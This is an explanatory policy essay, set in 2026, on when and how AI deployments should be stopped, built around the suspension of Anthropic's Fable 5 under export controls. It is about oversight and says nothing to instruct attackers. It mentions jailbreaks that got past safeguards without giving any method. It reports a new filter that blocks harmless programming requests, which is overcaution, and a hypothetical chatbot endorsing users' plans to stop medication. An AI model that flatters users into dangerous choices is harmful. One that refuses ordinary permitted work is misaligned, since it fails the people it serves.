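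Fable 5 went offline because of export controls imposed by the Commerce Department, not because of any of these rules. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in their use on AI models. Italy set a partial precedent in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In both cases a government stopped a chatbot with a law written for another purpose, and the shutdown went further than the order required or the legal concern suggested.

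### Emergency powers and agreements between companies

Anthropic responded to its own shutdown by asking for regulation, in the form of a lasting and transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers. Its July policy proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set this up, auditors could review the arguments under voluntary agreements.

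A government power can bind companies that would never sign an agreement. But in June the government ordered Anthropic to stop without telling it exactly why, so the company had to ask what would count as a repair. A better emergency power would require the authority to give its reasons, state the condition for lifting the order and review it after a few days. It would also allow smaller steps, like the restrictions O'Brien and colleagues list between blocking one user and deleting a model. For example, the government could have asked Anthropic to block all security work on Fable 5 while leaving the rest of the service running.

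No government has power over every AI model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, and the order did not affect Kimi.

Companies can agree among themselves more quickly. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools' capabilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would probably score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same and it exposed only routine defensive work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model. The scale would therefore help companies decide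 what to repair first without obliging any of them to stop a deployment.

Anthropic has also promised to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without either ever stopping. They need a shared condition that requires everyone to stop at once, and someone they both trust to announce when it has been met. Competitors who agree to withhold products may also need protection from competition law, which only a government can give. Advance agreements therefore work best with the backing of a public authority.

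### The cost of stopping too readily

Anthropic objected to the June order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes its warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The claim is self-interested but probably fair, because UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A rule that one jailbreak is enough to force a recall would therefore leave no model in service.

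Stopping a deployment can also remove protection. Mythos 5's partners were using the model to find and repair vulnerabilities, and they lost access too. Some US organisations regained it after government approval on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners when Fable 5 returned. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

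Rules for stopping a deployment may keep people from reporting faults. If a report of a modest weakness can shut down a product within days, a company has a reason to discourage its partners from looking for weaknesses. Williams and Freund point out that a threshold that triggers a pause creates the same incentive inside a company. A stop rule therefore needs a high enough threshold, and people who report problems below it need some protection.

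These losses are mostly recoverable. Customers had Opus 4.8 throughout the 18 days, and Fable 5 came back. By contrast, someone who stops essential medicine on a chatbot's advice may not recover. When officials or managers are unsure, a short, narrow stop with a fixed review date is usually better, provided a tested substitute exists. Where hospitals or emergency services depend on the model, the stop itself could hurt people, so the case for keeping a restricted version running is much stronger.

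### How to tell whether a stop rule binds

The 2026 record contains no clear example of a binding rule, meaning one that makes people stop when they would rather continue. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to stop, and companies chose the other stops themselves, after incidents that had already embarrassed them. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its most capable models in September, but nothing it has published shows that a rule written beforehand required the pause.

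The history of Anthropic's policy gives some evidence that the company loosens its own rules. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, reported this itself, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it began applying its stricter safeguards, it narrowed one of the security standards they included so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but rules do little to restrain a company that can rewrite them just before they apply.

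Records of rehearsals would be useful evidence if they showed who gave the order to withdraw the system, at what hour, how long the withdrawal took and whether the substitute worked. A company that rehearses only with its senior managers present has not shown that the night engineer can act without them. Rehearsals can show that a company is able to stop a deployment, but they are weak evidence of whether it is willing to when a competitor is about to launch.

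To judge whether a company obeys its own triggers, outsiders would need a log of every time a trigger fired, including any overrides by managers and their reasons. The log should also record each change to a trigger, so that readers can see whether the company raised the threshold just before a launch. An outside auditor should hold a copy, because the company could otherwise leave out embarrassing entries. Even a perfect record would be only modest evidence at first. A company that stops only 55 per cent of the time when a trigger fires still has about a one in 20 chance of stopping every time in the first five.

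The most convincing entry would be a costly stop that the company had promised in advance and made before anyone outside demanded it. For example, a company might withdraw a popular chatbot while its ratings and revenue were rising, because hourly tests had found too many answers endorsing a user's plan to stop taking medication. An outside body would then check the repair before the chatbot returned.
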